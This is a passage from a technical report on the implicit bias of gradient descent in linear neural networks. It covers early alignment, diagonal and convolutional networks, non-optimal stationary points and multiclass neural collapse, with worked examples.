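| 0.1 | 35.7° | 45.0° |
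| 0.01 | 44.9° | 45.0° |

When $\alpha$ is small, the direction comes within a degree of its limit by about $t=0.6$, regardless of $\alpha$'s exact value. The loss takes longer to fall, and the delay depends on $\alpha$. It reaches 1.9 at about $t=0.9$ for $\alpha=0.01$ and at about $t=2.3$ for $\alpha=10^{-4}$.

In the same example, doubling $W_1(0)$ and halving $W_2(0)$ is a change of coordinates that isn't a rotation. The starting map is still zero, but $a_0+b_0$ becomes $\alpha(\tfrac12,2)$ and the hidden direction $v_1$ ends at 76°. If this change commuted with training, it would rescale the layers and leave $v_1$ at 45°. The layer with the larger starting weights has more influence on the result.

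### Published work on early alignment

The closest published counterpart of the formula is a lemma in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), which studies two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units. These units multiply negative inputs by a smaller slope than positive ones. The loss is logistic, and the data are separable and symmetric, so that every point $x$ comes with a point $-x$ of the opposite label. The lemma shows that, from a small enough random start, the weights of neuron $k$ grow in proportion to the $k$-th entry of $a_0+b_0$, in the notation above, while they remain near zero. For the linear network, the bound above extends this to the end of training, but that bound is a short derivation and not a theorem from the paper.

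Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove a broader result that needs no assumptions on the data. It covers networks whose output quadruples when all the weights double, with either logistic or squared loss. If the initial weights are small enough, then while the weights are still small, they either shrink to nearly zero relative to their initial size or come close in direction to a stationary point of the correlation between the network's outputs and the labels. The stationary points are taken over weights of unit norm. For a two-layer linear network, this correlation is proportional to $W_2W_1\hat g$, and its maximisers are $W_1=v\hat g^T/\sqrt2$ and $W_2=v^T/\sqrt2$ for any unit vector $v$. The theorem therefore predicts the rank-one form but does not determine $v$, which has to be found from the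 linear equations.

In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) analyse the early phase in more detail for squared loss. They call it silent alignment, because the weights take up their final directions before the loss falls much. They derive the same linear equations for two layers and estimate the error from dropping the higher-order terms. Their analysis assumes whitened inputs, which vary equally in all directions. They find that without whitening, the first layer initially responds to one input direction and must realign as the loss falls, much like the turn from $(7,2,2)$ to $(1,1,1)$.

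Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, solve the whole training run exactly for networks with many outputs. They also assume whitened inputs, and they initialise the last layer at zero and the first layer as a small multiple of a random matrix with orthonormal structure. The singular directions of the map align in a time that does not depend on the initialisation scale, while the loss starts to fall only after a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse scale. They expect the early alignment to occur without whitening too, since the input correlations drop out of the linearised equations, but their closed-form solution requires whitened inputs. With one output, this initialisation has $a_0=0$, so by the formula above $v_1$ is the direction of $W_1(0)\hat g$.

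Exact solutions of this type tend to leave out the hidden direction. Martin and colleagues state their limits for the map and for products such as $W_2W_2^T$ and $W_1^TW_1$, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) also solves for products in which the hidden coordinates cancel. These products are the same for every rotated copy of a run. *From Lazy to Rich* allows unbalanced starts in which $\Delta_1$ is a multiple of the identity, but it sets the hidden width to the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. With one output, there is only one hidden neuron, so $v_1$ can only be $+1$ or $-1$.

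Imbalance has a more complicated effect in nonlinear networks. In two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights, the first-layer weights tend to align with a few directions determined by the data. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that an unbalanced initialisation can either strengthen or remove this tendency.

### Three or more layers

With three layers the leading-order equations near zero are

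$$\dot W_1=\kappa\,W_2^TW_3^T\hat g^T,\qquad \dot W_2=\kappa\,W_3^T(W_1\hat g)^T,\qquad \dot W_3=\kappa\,(W_2W_1\hat g)^T .$$

Every right-hand side is a product of two layers, so there is no linear part to solve. In general, each layer's gradient contains the other $L-1$ layers as factors, and its leading terms near zero have degree $L-1$, which equals one only at depth 2.

If $\theta(t)$ solves these equations at depth $L$, then so does $\alpha\,\theta(\alpha^{L-2}t)$. Scaling the starting weights by $\alpha < 1$ therefore scales the whole path by $\alpha$ and makes every part of it take $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ times as long. At depth 3, halving the starting weights doubles both the time to align and the time to escape from zero. At depth 2, halving them doesn't change the alignment time and adds a constant, $(\log 2)/\kappa$, to the escape time.

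Atanasov and colleagues confirmed this scaling on three-layer linear networks with 30 inputs and 50 hidden neurons per layer, trained on synthetic whitened data. As the initial weights got smaller, the time for the first layer to align with the right input direction and the time for the loss to halve grew at the same rate. Alignment still came first in every case they plotted. Their measure tracks the input side of the first layer, so it gives little information about when the hidden directions settle.

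A theorem of Jacot and colleagues implies that the hidden directions settle. It assumes Gaussian initial weights multiplied by $\alpha$ and measures time from the moment of escape. As $\alpha\to0$, the run converges to a fixed path of a network with one neuron per hidden layer, embedded in the wide network and then rotated. The data determine this path, and the initial weights determine the rotation. They prove that this convergence happens with probability 1 for networks of up to three layers and with probability at least ½ for deeper ones, where they cannot rule out that some runs get stuck at zero or at a connected stationary point. They conjecture that the probability is 1 at every depth. The theorem requires the gradient at the zero map to have a single largest singular value. This always holds for networks with one output, because the gradient is then a vector.

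A small initialisation still selects definite hidden directions in a deep network, but finding them seems to require integrating the equations. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) describes the corresponding result for general homogeneous networks, in which small weights either converge in direction to a stationary point of the correlation or become approximately zero, depending on where they start.

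### The distribution over random starts

We can describe how the hidden directions vary between runs without following any single run. Suppose the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and the same variance within each layer. Multiplying a matrix of such weights by an orthogonal matrix on either side leaves its distribution unchanged, so the rotated start $O_jW_jO_{j-1}^T$ is as likely as the original. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) makes the same observation about whole training trajectories and notes that it fails for arbitrary linear transformations.

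In runs whose loss goes to zero, the hidden directions converge, by Ji and Telgarsky's 2020 theorem. A rotation does not change the loss, so the rotated run's loss goes to zero exactly when the original's does. The symmetry therefore still holds when we condition on the loss going to zero, so $(v_1,\ldots,v_{L-1})$ has the same distribution as $(O_1v_1,\ldots,O_{L-1}v_{L-1})$ for every choice of the rotations.

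Let the $O_j$ be drawn independently and uniformly at random. Whatever the $v_j$ are, the vectors $O_jv_j$ are independent, and each is uniform on its sphere. They have the same distribution as the $v_j$, so the hidden directions are also independent and uniform. This holds at every depth and initialisation scale. The formula for small two-layer initialisations is consistent with this result, because $a_0+b_0$ is a sum of two independent Gaussian vectors whose distributions are the same in every direction.

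The path of $w$ is the same in all the rotated copies, so the hidden directions are also independent of that path. Even a complete record of the classifier and the loss during training would give no information about the hidden directions.

If the hidden direction is uniformly distributed, one neuron in a two-neuron layer produces more than 90% of the squared hidden output in about 41% of runs. In wide layers the squared output is spread over many neurons, and each of the $n$ neurons produces $1/n$ of it on average. The cosine between the hidden directions of two independent runs has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.1 for 100 neurons. Two wide networks with practically the same classifier will therefore usually have nearly perpendicular hidden directions.

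Someone who has the starting weights can still predict the direction. In a wide two-layer network whose weights all start with the same small variance, $W_2(0)^T$ and $W_1(0)\hat g$ have about the same length and are nearly perpendicular, so the final direction lies about 45° from each.

Many programs draw the starting weights uniformly from an interval instead. Reordering the neurons or flipping their signs leaves the distribution of these weights unchanged, but other rotations do not. This initialisation therefore favours no neuron over another, but the hidden directions need not be uniformly distributed.

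### What growth makes negligible

The start also fixes quantities that stop mattering as the weights grow. In the exact two-neuron example, the imbalance matrix has diagonal entries $\alpha^2$ and $-\alpha^2$ for the whole run. The hidden direction of $W_2$ and the output direction of $W_1$ start 90° apart, and at any later time

$$\sin(\text{angle between them})=\frac{\alpha^2}{\|W_2\|^2}.$$

The numerator is constant and the denominator grows without limit, so the angle tends to zero, though with $\alpha=1$ it is still 6.8° at a loss of $10^{-6}$. The parts of $W_1$ that act on input directions absent from the data also become a vanishing fraction of the layer, but they can still affect the classifier at a finite loss.

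The hidden directions persist because growth multiplies all the entries of $v_j$ by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. The imbalance does not determine these directions. In the balanced example, $\Delta_1$ is zero for every $\theta$. In any two-layer network, reversing the sign of all the weights replaces $v_1$ with $-v_1$ but leaves $w$ and $\Delta_1$ unchanged.

The loss doesn't favour any hidden direction later in training either. If someone rotates the hidden coordinates halfway through a run, the classifier follows exactly the path it would have taken without the rotation, and the weights converge to the rotated directions.

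## Diagonal and convolutional networks

Diagonal and convolutional networks can compute every linear map that a fully connected network can, but they may converge to a different classifier. The classifier they reach can depend on the depth and, in some cases, on the starting weights. On the example dataset, the same three-layer diagonal network can converge to $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ or $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$, depending on its starting weights.

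### The margin problem of a diagonal network

In a diagonal network, the least total squared norm of any weights that produce $w$ is $L\sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}$. The margin problem for the classifier is therefore

$$\min\ \sum_i|w_i|^{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot z_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

This is the $\ell_{2/L}$ margin problem, named after the $\ell_p$ norm $(\sum_i|w_i|^p)^{1/p}$. At depth 1 it gives the Euclidean max-margin classifier, and at depth 2 it minimises the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of absolute values. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the limiting classifier is a stationary point of this problem, under the convergence assumptions of their general theorem. At depth 2 the problem is convex, so a stationary point is a global optimum. For deeper networks it is not convex, and finding the global optimum is computationally intractable in general, so they guarantee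 only a stationary point.

The exponent $2/L$ explains why these networks favour sparse classifiers, in which most coordinates are zero. When a data point has equal entries in two coordinates, splitting a weight of 1 evenly between them changes the penalty from 1 to $2^{1-2/L}$, which is less than 1 at depth 1, equal to 1 at depth 2 and greater than 1 from depth 3 on. So a single layer spreads the weight, and networks with three or more layers concentrate it. Two-layer networks also concentrate the weight when the entries differ. For the single point $z=(1,2)$, the Euclidean solution (depth 1) is $(1,2)/5$, but the $\ell_1$ solution (depth 2) is $(0,\tfrac12)$.

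The first-order conditions show how depth can weaken the guarantee. Let $s=\sum_i\lambda_iz_i$ be a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. At depth 2, a stationary $w$ needs $s_i=\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$ where $w_i\neq0$, and $|s_i|\le1$ where $w_i=0$. The second condition ensures that using another coordinate would not improve the solution. At depth $L\ge3$, $s_i$ must be proportional to $\operatorname{sign}(w_i)|w_i|^{2/L-1}$ where $w_i\neq0$, but it is unconstrained where $w_i=0$. A deep diagonal network can therefore converge to a classifier that ignores the most useful coordinate in the data.

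For the example dataset, working through these conditions at any depth above 2 leaves exactly three stationary directions: $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$.

### Three starts on the example dataset

Let every layer start with the same vector $u(0)$. The layers then stay equal throughout training, as Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, point out, and $w_i=u_i^L$. Write $g=-\nabla\mathcal L(w)$. For positive weights, gradient flow gives

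$$\dot u_i=u_i^{L-1}g_i,\qquad \dot w_i=L\,w_i^{2-2/L}g_i .$$

*Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Li, 2026) derives the second equation without using the form of the loss. Dividing it by $w_i$ gives the relative growth rate $L\,w_i^{1-2/L}g_i$. At depth 2, this rate does not depend on the size of $w_i$. In deeper networks, larger coordinates also grow faster in relative terms, so an early lead can widen without limit.

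Suppose first that $u(0)=\alpha(2,1,1)$. The second and third coordinates start equal and stay equal, so both data points always have the same $w\cdot z_i$. Then $g$ is a multiple of $z_1+z_2=(2,2,2)$, and all three entries of $g$ equal some positive number $h(t)$.

**Depth 2.** All three coordinates of $w$ grow by the same factor. The network starts at $w=\alpha^2(4,1,1)$ and keeps that direction forever. This agrees with Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, because the $\ell_1$ problem has many solutions here. Adding the constraints $a+2b\ge1$ and $a+2c\ge1$ gives $a+b+c\ge1$, so the $\ell_1$ norm is at least 1. Every vector

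$$\left(a,\ \tfrac{1-a}2,\ \tfrac{1-a}2\right),\qquad 0\le a\le1,$$

attains this minimum, and $(4,1,1)/6$ is the one with $a=\tfrac23$.

At depth 3, $\dot u_i=h\,u_i^2$, so each reciprocal $1/u_i$ falls at the same rate $h$. The reciprocals start at $1/(2\alpha)$, $1/\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$. As $u_1$ grows without limit, its reciprocal approaches zero and the other two approach $1/(2\alpha)$. So $u_2$ and $u_3$ never exceed $2\alpha$, and the classifier tends to $(1,0,0)$.

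From $u(0)=\alpha(1,2,2)$, the second and third coordinates outgrow the first instead, and the direction of the three-layer network tends to $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$. If all the weights start equal, the coordinates grow equally and the direction stays at $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$. The following table gives the limits up to scaling, with the single-layer network started at $w=u(0)$.

| Start $u(0)$ | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
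|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha(2,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(4,1,1)$ | $(1,0,0)$ |
| $\alpha(1,2,2)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,4,4)$ | $(0,1,1)$ |
| $\alpha(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ | $(1,1,1)$ |

The classifiers in the table disagree on the new point $(1,-1,-1)$, which $(4,1,1)$ and $(1,0,0)$ label $+1$ and the others label $-1$. Neither further training nor changing $\alpha$ removes the disagreement, although large starting weights can delay the approach to the limit until the loss is extremely small.

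The three depth-3 limits are not equally good solutions of the $\ell_{2/3}$ problem. Scaled so that $w\cdot z_i=1$, they lie on the segment above, where the cost is

$$a^{2/3}+2\left(\tfrac{1-a}2\right)^{2/3}.$$

The objective is 1 at $(1,0,0)$, the global optimum, and 1.26 at $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a local optimum. Its largest value on the segment is 1.44, at $(1,1,1)/3$. That point is stationary but not a local optimum, because a small move along the segment in either direction lowers the objective. A run started at $\alpha(1.01,1,1)$ ends at $(1,0,0)$ instead, although $u_2$ and $u_3$ first grow to about 101 times their initial size.

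### A conserved quantity that decides the limit

The outcome from other positive starts follows from a fact used earlier, that $(2,-1,-1)$ is perpendicular to both data points. The gradient therefore always satisfies $2g_1-g_2-g_3=0$. With equal layers, the equation for $\dot u_i$ turns this into a different conserved quantity at each depth:

$$2u_1-u_2-u_3,\qquad 2\log u_1-\log u_2-\log u_3,\qquad \frac2{u_1}-\frac1{u_2}-\frac1{u_3},$$

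for depths 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

At depth 1, the conserved difference becomes negligible as the weights grow, and the start is forgotten. At depth 2, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the conserved quantity unchanged, so growth cannot make it negligible and it restricts the direction permanently. The limit must also lie on the segment of $\ell_1$ solutions, where the last two coordinates are equal. It is therefore proportional to

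$$\big(w_1(0),\ \sqrt{w_2(0)w_3(0)},\ \sqrt{w_2(0)w_3(0)}\big).$$

A two-layer network started at $u(0)=\alpha(2,1,4)$, for example, has $w(0)=\alpha^2(4,1,16)$ and converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$.

At depth 3, all the reciprocals would go to zero if every weight grew without limit, so some weight must stay bounded unless the conserved quantity is zero. If the quantity is positive, $u_1$ stays bounded and the classifier tends to $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$. If it is negative, $u_2$ or $u_3$ stays bounded. The first-order conditions then force the second and third coordinates to tend to zero, so the classifier tends to $(1,0,0)$. The start $\alpha(2,1,4)$ makes the conserved quantity $-0.25/\alpha$, so the three-layer network's classifier tends to $(1,0,0)$.

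In simulations, Moroshko and colleagues found that the limit can also depend on the scale of the starting weights. Their networks have two chains of weights for each coordinate, one with a minus sign, so that $w_i=u_{+,i}^L-u_{-,i}^L$. All the weights start at $\alpha$, which makes the starting map zero at every scale. On a dataset with several $\ell_1$ solutions, two-layer networks reached the one with the smallest Euclidean norm when $\alpha$ was large and the one with the largest when $\alpha$ was small.

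Moroshko and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on two datasets with ten input coordinates. The first had ten random points. Its $\ell_{2/3}$ problem had many local optima, and the starting weights determined which one a run approached. The second had four points, each with a 1 in the first coordinate and smaller random numbers in the rest. Runs with large starting weights reached the global optimum on this dataset. They suggest that sparse structure in the data may help, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

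The exponent $2/L$ also depends on the loss. In underdetermined regression with squared loss, the weights stay finite. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* proves that in this setting, for a class of networks that includes diagonal ones and a particular choice of starting weights, gradient flow minimises a function that lies between a weighted $\ell_1$ norm and the $\ell_2$ norm, depending on the initialisation scale. Li studies a loss that does not change when $w$ is multiplied by a constant, and shows that $\sum_iw_i^{2/L}$ then stays constant during training.

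### Convolutional networks and frequencies

Gunasekar and colleagues study networks with convolutional layers followed by a fully connected last layer. Each filter is as long as the input and wraps around at the ends as it slides.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a sum of waves. Each wave has a complex coefficient $\hat w_k$, whose absolute value gives the wave's strength and whose phase gives its position. Convolution multiplies the coefficients separately at each frequency, so the coefficients of the end-to-end map are products of the layers' coefficients:

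$$\hat w_k=\hat u_{1,k}\,\hat u_{2,k}\cdots\hat u_{L,k}.$$

In Fourier coordinates, the convolutional network is a diagonal network. The Fourier transform preserves Euclidean length, so the least total squared norm of weights that produce $w$ is $L\sum_k|\hat w_k|^{2/L}$, where $\hat w$ denotes the Fourier coefficients of $w$, not the max-margin vector.

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges in direction to a stationary point of the problem of minimising $\sum_k|\hat w_k|^{2/L}$ subject to the same margin constraints. Besides the earlier assumptions, they assume that the phases converge. At depth 2, the limit is again a global optimum. Gradient descent on these networks is therefore biased towards classifiers made of few frequencies, more strongly as depth increases.

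A single data point is enough to separate the three architectures. Take only $z_1=(1,2,0)$ and train two-layer networks.

- The fully connected network converges to the direction of $(1,2,0)$, which is the Euclidean max-margin classifier.
- The diagonal network converges to $(0,1,0)$, because the second coordinate has the largest entry.
- The convolutional network converges to $(1,1,1)$. The three Fourier coefficients of $z_1$ have absolute values $\sqrt3$, 1 and 1, so the constant wave is the cheapest way to reach $w\cdot z_1=1$.

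For two layers and one data point, *A Unifying View* proves results of this kind without assuming convergence. The proof requires only that the first layer start larger than the second along each of a set of directions determined by the data point.

When trained on both points of the example dataset, the convolutional and fully connected networks reach the same solution. The max-margin classifier, $(1,1,1)/3$, consists of a single wave, so its $\ell_{2/L}$ norm in Fourier coordinates equals its Euclidean length. Every other vector that meets the constraints has a larger Euclidean length, and its $\ell_{2/L}$ norm is at least that length. The max-margin classifier is therefore the global optimum at every depth, and a check of the first-order conditions shows that there are no other stationary points. On the same data, a diagonal network of depth 3 or more has its global optimum at $(1,0,0)$,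 which contains all three frequencies in equal amounts.

Practical filters are much shorter than the input, and Gunasekar and colleagues leave the case of short filters open. A filter of width 1 multiplies the input by a number, so the smallest squared norm of the weights with which a two-layer network can represent $w$ is $2\|w\|$, and the margin problem is the Euclidean one. Increasing the filter width from 1 to the full input length therefore replaces the Euclidean norm with the $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (2021) studies two-layer networks with filters of any width, and shows that when the input has a single channel, such as a greyscale image, the smallest norm does not depend on the number of parallel filters.

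*Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks* (2021) extends the Fourier result to layers built around other symmetries, such as rotations. The Fourier coefficients can then be matrices, and training penalises the $2/L$ powers of their singular values, which favours low-rank matrices.

### Results with fewer assumptions

*A Unifying View* covers diagonal and full-width convolutional networks in one theorem. The theorem applies to any network that becomes diagonal after a fixed, data-independent change of coordinates in each layer. It requires a condition that can be checked before training, instead of assuming that the loss goes to zero.

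For a diagonal network, the condition is that in every coordinate $i$, the last layer's weight starts smaller in absolute value than the weight of every other layer. The conservation law for norms applies to each coordinate separately, so $u_{l,i}^2-u_{L,i}^2$ stays constant during training. If this difference is at least some $\lambda>0$ for every layer before the last, then those layers' weights satisfy $|u_{l,i}|\ge\sqrt\lambda$. The gradient for the last layer is therefore at least $\lambda^{(L-1)/2}$ times the gradient with respect to $w$, and the loss goes to zero by the same argument as for fully connected networks.

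The condition holds with probability 1 if any one layer is set to zero and the others are drawn at random. The equal layers used above do not satisfy it, but the loss in that example still goes to zero because the starting weights are positive and no $z_i$ has a negative entry, so every weight can only grow.

The theorem still assumes that the gradient with respect to $w$ converges in direction. The conference version claimed to prove this, but a later correction withdrew the claim. The difficulty is with coordinates that become negligible. The gradient for a single weight is $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w_i$ times the other weights in the chain. If those weights are vanishingly small compared with the rest of the network, one can infer little about $\partial\mathcal L/\partial w_i$ from the convergence of the weights. At depth 2, these are the coordinates for which one must check $|s_i|\le1$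 to conclude that the limit is an optimum.

### Stationary points that are not optima

Training a homogeneous network leads to a stationary point of the weight problem. In fully connected linear networks, this point is always an optimum, but Vardi and colleagues found counterexamples in other architectures.

Their simplest one is a two-layer diagonal network with a single data point, $z=(1,2)$, and both layers starting at $(1,0)$. The gradient for each weight in the second chain contains the other weight as a factor. Both are zero, so neither can move. The network converges in direction to $(1,0)$ in both layers, although the second coordinate is more useful. Now replace $(1,0)$ in each layer with

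$$\left(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon},\ \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\right).$$

Then $w\cdot z=(1-\varepsilon)+2\cdot\tfrac\varepsilon2=1$ as before, but the squared norm of each layer falls from 1 to $1-\varepsilon/2$, so the limit is not even a local optimum. If the second entry of $z$ is larger, the limit can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor.

This start belongs to the negligible set that Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem excludes, and at depth 2 a small change to the start can prevent the failure. If both layers start at $(1,\delta)$ with any $\delta\ne0$, the weights at a later time are $(e^s,\delta e^{2s})$ for some growing $s$. The second coordinate eventually dominates, and the network reaches the $\ell_1$ optimum.

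At depth 3, the corresponding failure occurs for a whole range of starts. For $\delta>0$, the reciprocals of the weights are $1-s$ and $1/\delta-2s$. The first reaches zero before the second whenever $\delta<\tfrac12$, so all these starts lead to $(1,0)$. That point has an $\ell_{2/3}$ penalty of 1, compared with 0.63 for $(0,\tfrac12)$. It is still a local optimum, because switching on a chain of three tiny weights of size $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^2$ to the norm but only about $\varepsilon^3$ to the output.

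#### When no neuron vanishes

For two-layer linear networks without shared weights, Vardi and colleagues recover global optimality under one condition: in the limit, every hidden neuron must have nonzero incoming weights. Some connections may be missing, so the result covers diagonal networks. To see why it holds, let $p_j$ be the incoming weight vector of neuron $j$, $q_j$ its outgoing weight, and $r_j=q_jp_j$ its contribution to $w$. The least squared norm that produces $r_j$ is $2\|r_j\|$, so the weight problem becomes

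$$\min\ 2\sum_j\|r_j\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jr_j\cdot z_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i .$$

This problem is convex, so the first-order conditions for the $r_j$ are sufficient for a global optimum. The first-order conditions for the weights imply them if no neuron has zero weights. A neuron with zero weights breaks this implication because it satisfies its own first-order conditions for any data.

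Vardi and colleagues argue that the condition is reasonable because trained networks often have no such neurons. But for diagonal networks it rules out sparse limits, because a zero coordinate in the limit is a neuron that has vanished. If no coordinate vanishes at depth 2, $s$ must equal $\pm1$ in all $d$ coordinates, and with fewer than $d$ data points this happens only for special data. The example dataset is one such case because $z_1+z_2$ has equal entries, and the theorem confirms that $(4,1,1)$ is optimal. The theorem does not apply to the run from $(1,\delta)$ above, even though that run reaches a global optimum.

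Shared weights can break the guarantee even when every neuron is active. In another of Vardi and colleagues' examples, a two-weight filter is applied to two separate patches of one input, $(4,1/\sqrt2)$ and $(-4,1/\sqrt2)$, and the last layer adds the two results. The filter starts at $(0,1)$, and the two last-layer weights start equal. The entries $4$ and $-4$ cancel in the gradient throughout training, so the filter's first weight stays at 0. The limit is not a local optimum, because giving the filter a small first weight and making the last-layer weights slightly unequal reduces the norm while keeping every $w\cdot z_i$ at least 1.

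#### Deeper networks

At depth 3 or more, the condition that no neuron vanishes no longer guarantees a locally maximal margin. Vardi and colleagues' counterexample is a diagonal network with one data point, $z=(1,1)$, and all weights starting at 1. By symmetry, the two coordinates stay equal and every neuron remains active. Shifting a little weight from one coordinate to the other lowers the norm, just as it does at $(1,1,1)/3$ in the example dataset. These constructions show that convergence to a stationary point does not by itself imply a locally maximal margin. Vardi and colleagues leave open how often random starts lead to such points in linear networks.

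Later theorems for broader settings also guarantee convergence only to a stationary point. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to mirror flow, a family of training methods that replace the Euclidean geometry of gradient flow with another. It proves convergence to a stationary point of a margin problem suited to that geometry.

A weaker guarantee holds for linear networks of every depth, with or without missing and shared weights. Once training has reached a loss below 1, each layer converges to a global optimum of its own margin problem, in which the other layers are fixed at their limiting weights. This problem is convex because $w$ is linear in the weights of the remaining layer, so its first-order conditions are sufficient for a global optimum. Any improvement on the solution must therefore change at least two layers at once.

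In the three-layer example, even changing two layers together does not reduce the total squared norm. At the stationary point $(1,1,1)/3$, the third layer multiplies every coordinate by the same number, so changing the other two amounts to solving an $\ell_1$ problem. Every point on the segment has the same $\ell_1$ norm, so moving along it gives no reduction. Changing all three layers together can reduce the total squared norm from 4.33 at the stationary point to 3 at $(1,0,0)$.

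## Networks with more than two classes

A network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes usually has one output per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its end-to-end map is a matrix $M$ with $K$ rows, and the score of class $c$ is $m_c\cdot x$, where $m_c$ is row $c$. The weight norm needed to produce $M$ depends on its singular values, whereas with one output the weight norm needed to produce $w$ depends only on the length of $w$. Depth affects whether many moderate singular values need more weight norm than a few large ones, so fully connected networks of different depths can have different max-margin classifiers when there are three or more classes.

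### The multiclass margin problem

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a point $x$ of class $y$ is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{c\neq y}e^{-(m_y-m_c)\cdot x}\Big).$$

The loss depends only on the gaps $(m_y-m_c)\cdot x$ between the correct score and the others. The data are separable if some $M$ makes every gap positive, and the margin is the smallest gap divided by a norm of $M$. For $L$ weight matrices with wide enough hidden layers, the least-norm formula for several outputs turns the margin problem into

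$$\min\ \sum_i\sigma_i(M)^{2/L}\quad\text{subject to}\quad (m_{y_i}-m_c)\cdot x_i\ge1\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } c\neq y_i .$$

A network with one layer therefore favours a small Frobenius norm, and one with two layers favours a small sum of singular values. Networks with $L \ge 3$ layers favour low rank, but the problem is then not convex and can have several local optima.

For one-layer networks, the theory for many classes is nearly as complete as for two. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, credit Ravi and coauthors (2024) with extending Soudry and colleagues' theorem to many classes, for cross-entropy and other losses with exponential tails. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) states the cross-entropy result, which is that gradient descent with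 a small enough step converges in direction to the max-margin $M$ on almost all separable datasets.

In deeper networks, Ji and Telgarsky's rank-one argument no longer applies, because the last layer has several rows. As the weights grow, the layers still become balanced in the limit, so they share their nonzero singular values and adjacent layers have matching singular directions. However, any number of these directions can remain. Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the weight problem, once the total loss has fallen below $\log 2$.

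The gradient of every gap with respect to $M$ has columns that sum to zero, so at a stationary point the columns of $M$ also sum to zero. With two classes, the rows of $M$ are therefore $w/2$ and $-w/2$ for some vector $w$, and the only nonzero singular value of $M$ is $\|w\|/\sqrt2$. The algebra for one output then applies, so $w$ is the max-margin vector at every depth. On the example dataset, the rows are $\pm(1,1,1)/6$. With $K$ classes, the same argument shows only that $M$ has rank at most $K-1$.

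### Neural collapse and a linear model of it

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a regular pattern in classifiers that had trained long after fitting their data. Call the output of the last hidden layer on an input its features. They found that

- the features of all training examples in a class converge to one point, the class mean;
- the class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles, and so form a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four);
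- the rows of the last layer point in the same directions as the class means.

This pattern is called neural collapse. The score matrix is then a multiple of $S=I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) ask in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* whether depth alone, without any penalty on the weights, changes this outcome. They train a deep linear network with cross-entropy on orthogonal unit vectors, one for each training example. The first weight matrix then has a separate column for each example, so training can give each example any first-layer features. Theorists use this model to represent a network flexible enough to produce any features.

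With one example per class, the inputs are the standard basis vectors, so column $c$ of $M$ holds the scores for the example of class $c$. The constraints are $M_{cc}-M_{c'c}\ge1$ for every $c'\neq c$. With more examples per class, the collapsed solution repeats these columns.

With two weight matrices, the global optima of the margin problem are the collapsed solutions and its other stationary points are saddles, so it has no bad local optima. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, attribute this result to Ji and coauthors. The result doesn't rule out a training run that ends at a saddle. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* proves convergence to collapse from a special family of initializations, described below, although some of these runs stay near a saddle for an arbitrarily long time.

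### When collapse stops being the optimum

For four classes, compare the collapsed matrix with one of lower rank:

$$S=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}3&-1&-1&-1\\-1&3&-1&-1\\-1&-1&3&-1\\-1&-1&-1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

$S$ and $C$ both have a smallest gap of 1. $S$ has three singular values equal to 1, so its objective is 3 at every depth. $C$ has two singular values equal to 2, so its objective with $L$ weight matrices is $2\cdot2^{2/L}$, which is 8, 4, 3.17 and 2.83 for $L = 1, 2, 3$ and $4$. With four or more matrices, $C$ can be represented with less weight norm than $S$.

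The two matrices classify some inputs differently. On the new input $(3,2,2,0)$, $S$ predicts class 1, while $C$ gives the scores $(1,-1,2,-2)$ and so predicts class 3.

$C$ places the four classes at the corners of a square, in two opposite pairs. With more classes, the corresponding shape is the cross-polytope, which has $K/2$ perpendicular axes with a class at each end. Garrod and colleagues use it to prove that collapse is not globally optimal with three weight matrices and at least six classes, or with at least four matrices and at least four classes (their Theorem 3.1). They use $L$ for the number of hidden layers, so they write these cases as $L=2$ with $K\ge6$ and $L\ge3$ with $K\ge4$. In this report, $L$ still counts weight matrices. For odd $K$, they leave one class unpaired.

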